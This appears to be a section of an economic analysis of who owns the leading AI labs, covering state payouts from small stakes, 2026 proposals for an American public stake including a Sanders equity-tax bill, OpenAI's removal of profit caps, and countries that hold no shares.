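### What $1 trillion a year would mean for one state

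In the example, the three labs together pay out $1 trillion a year. By comparison, the S&P 500 companies paid their shareholders about $1.6 trillion in dividends and buybacks in 2024. If a state owned 1% of each lab and paid no American tax, it would receive $10 billion a year, which would make a large difference to a small country but almost none to a big one.

| Country | Approximate GDP | $10 billion as a share of GDP | Amount per resident |
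|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $220 billion | 4.5% | $3,200 |
| UAE | $560 billion | 1.8% | $900 |
| Singapore | $600 billion | 1.7% | $1,600 |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 0.2% | $80 |
| India | $4.2 trillion | 0.2% | $7 |

Singapore already spends about $20 billion a year of its investment returns through the government budget, so its shares in the labs would add about half that amount. The extra money would be welcome, but it wouldn't replace the country's income if AI destroyed a large part of its economy.

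One per cent of all three companies would cost about $41 billion at Anthropic's November offer price, OpenAI's latest valuation and SpaceX's listing valuation. Payouts of $10 billion a year would recover that cost in about four years. Shares that were sure to pay so much would cost far more, so investors evidently think payouts on this scale are unlikely or a long way off. If investors are wrong, a state that buys now would do extremely well, provided it could keep its stake from shrinking.

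### Plans for an American public stake

Three American proposals in 2026 would have given the public a stake in the labs. Their effect on foreign shareholders depends on where the public's shares come from.

When President Trump spoke in June about government stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, he did not specify how the government would acquire them. If it bought existing shares on the stock market, foreign holders would keep their percentages. If it bought new shares at the market price, their percentages would fall but the value of their holdings would not. The government's 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel was less favourable to existing owners. The government took about 10% of the company in new shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was almost $25, and paid with grants it had already awarded. None of the three labs is publicly known to have agreed to a government stake since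 Trump's remarks.

The Financial Times reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to an American public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Foreign shareholders would lose little. If the companies issued new shares for the fund, a 1% stake would become 0.95%. SoftBank's planned 13% of OpenAI, worth about $111 billion at the latest valuation, would lose about $5.5 billion. Foreigners would lose nothing if an American shareholder, such as the OpenAI Foundation, donated shares it already owned. No lab is known to have adopted the plan.

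Bernie Sanders's bill would halve foreign investors' stakes in the biggest AI companies. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on these companies, payable in stock to a sovereign wealth fund. If the companies issued new shares to pay it, a 1% holder would be left with 0.5%. GIC's stake in Anthropic would fall from about $15 billion to $7.5 billion at the offer price, with no compensation. Sanders calls the measure a tax, and American courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking of property that the government must pay for.

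The bill applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million and gives the government equal representation on their boards, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) puts the fund at $7 trillion and its first annual dividend at 5%, or about $1,000 for everyone in the United States. A 50% stake in the three labs was worth only about $1.8 trillion when Sanders introduced the bill in June, so the $7 trillion estimate must include much larger companies.

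Sanders had not discussed the bill with the administration, but he believed members of both parties would support it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in January 2027.

A modest public stake might make foreign shareholders safer. Americans who received some of the profits might be less eager to confiscate the rest, and their government would lose money if it damaged the company. Norway's state owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and foreign investors have held shares alongside it for more than 20 years. But an American public fund would gain from any measure that cancelled foreigners' shares, and the same government would control both the fund and the law.

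### The removal of OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI has already changed the basic terms of ownership once, in 2019, when it capped investors' profits. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and later investors had lower limits. Anything above the caps would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent for the benefit of humanity, so in principle people who owned no shares had a claim on the largest possible profits.

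OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns by giving them ordinary stock. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

This change leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI does fairly well and worse off if it does extremely well. Suppose the caps let investors receive at most *C* in total and the company eventually pays out *V*. Under the old terms, the foundation would get *V* − *C* once investors had reached their caps. Under the new terms, it gets 0.26*V*, ignoring the warrant and later dilution. The new terms give it more as long as *V* is less than *C*/0.74. If *C* were $1 trillion, the foundation would get the same amount under either set of terms at a total payout of about $1.35 trillion. At a total payout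 of $10 trillion, it would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

Foreign shareholders gained from OpenAI's restructuring, which one of them, SoftBank, had helped bring about. In early 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the amount could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. This is a clearer example of investor influence than anything known about the Gulf funds, and SoftBank used that influence to increase its own claim on OpenAI's profits.

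The caps were in OpenAI's own documents, and the company, its investors and two state attorneys general agreed on new terms without a new law. A future revision could leave foreign holders worse off if they had less bargaining power by then. For instance, the US government might make new caps a condition of a rescue or a large contract.

### Countries that own nothing

The known state funds and large companies with direct stakes come from seven foreign countries, which have about 2.5% of the world's people. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria are not among them. The count of seven leaves out some smaller owners, such as Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invested in Anthropic in 2025.

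Some countries own more of the AI developers than their direct stakes show. Norway's oil fund has recently held a little over 1% of each of Amazon and Google's parent, which together own 28% of Anthropic. That gives Norway an indirect stake of about 0.3%, roughly a third of what GIC holds. However, Amazon and Google will decide how much of any Anthropic profit reaches their shareholders.

The public offering did little for poorer countries. Bercea reports that outside the United States, Anthropic offered shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and some other European countries. Individual investors, including Americans, received less than 20% of the shares in total. People elsewhere could buy once trading began, but the first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price.

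Foreign ownership today therefore gives only a few wealthy states and investors a claim on AI's profits. Countries without shares would still benefit as customers, who receive most of the money in the example. If countries received the customers' $12 trillion in proportion to their GDP, India would get about $420 billion a year, more than 40 times what it would earn from a 1% stake in each lab. Even Qatar would get over $20 billion, twice the income from such a stake.

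Shares become more useful if competition fails to hold prices down. If the labs raised prices enough to take another $6 trillion from customers, with no change in their costs, a 1% stake would bring in an extra $24 billion after tax and reinvestment. Qatar would lose about $11 billion as a customer, so the stake would more than make up for the higher prices. India would lose about $210 billion, and the same stake would recover only about a ninth of that.
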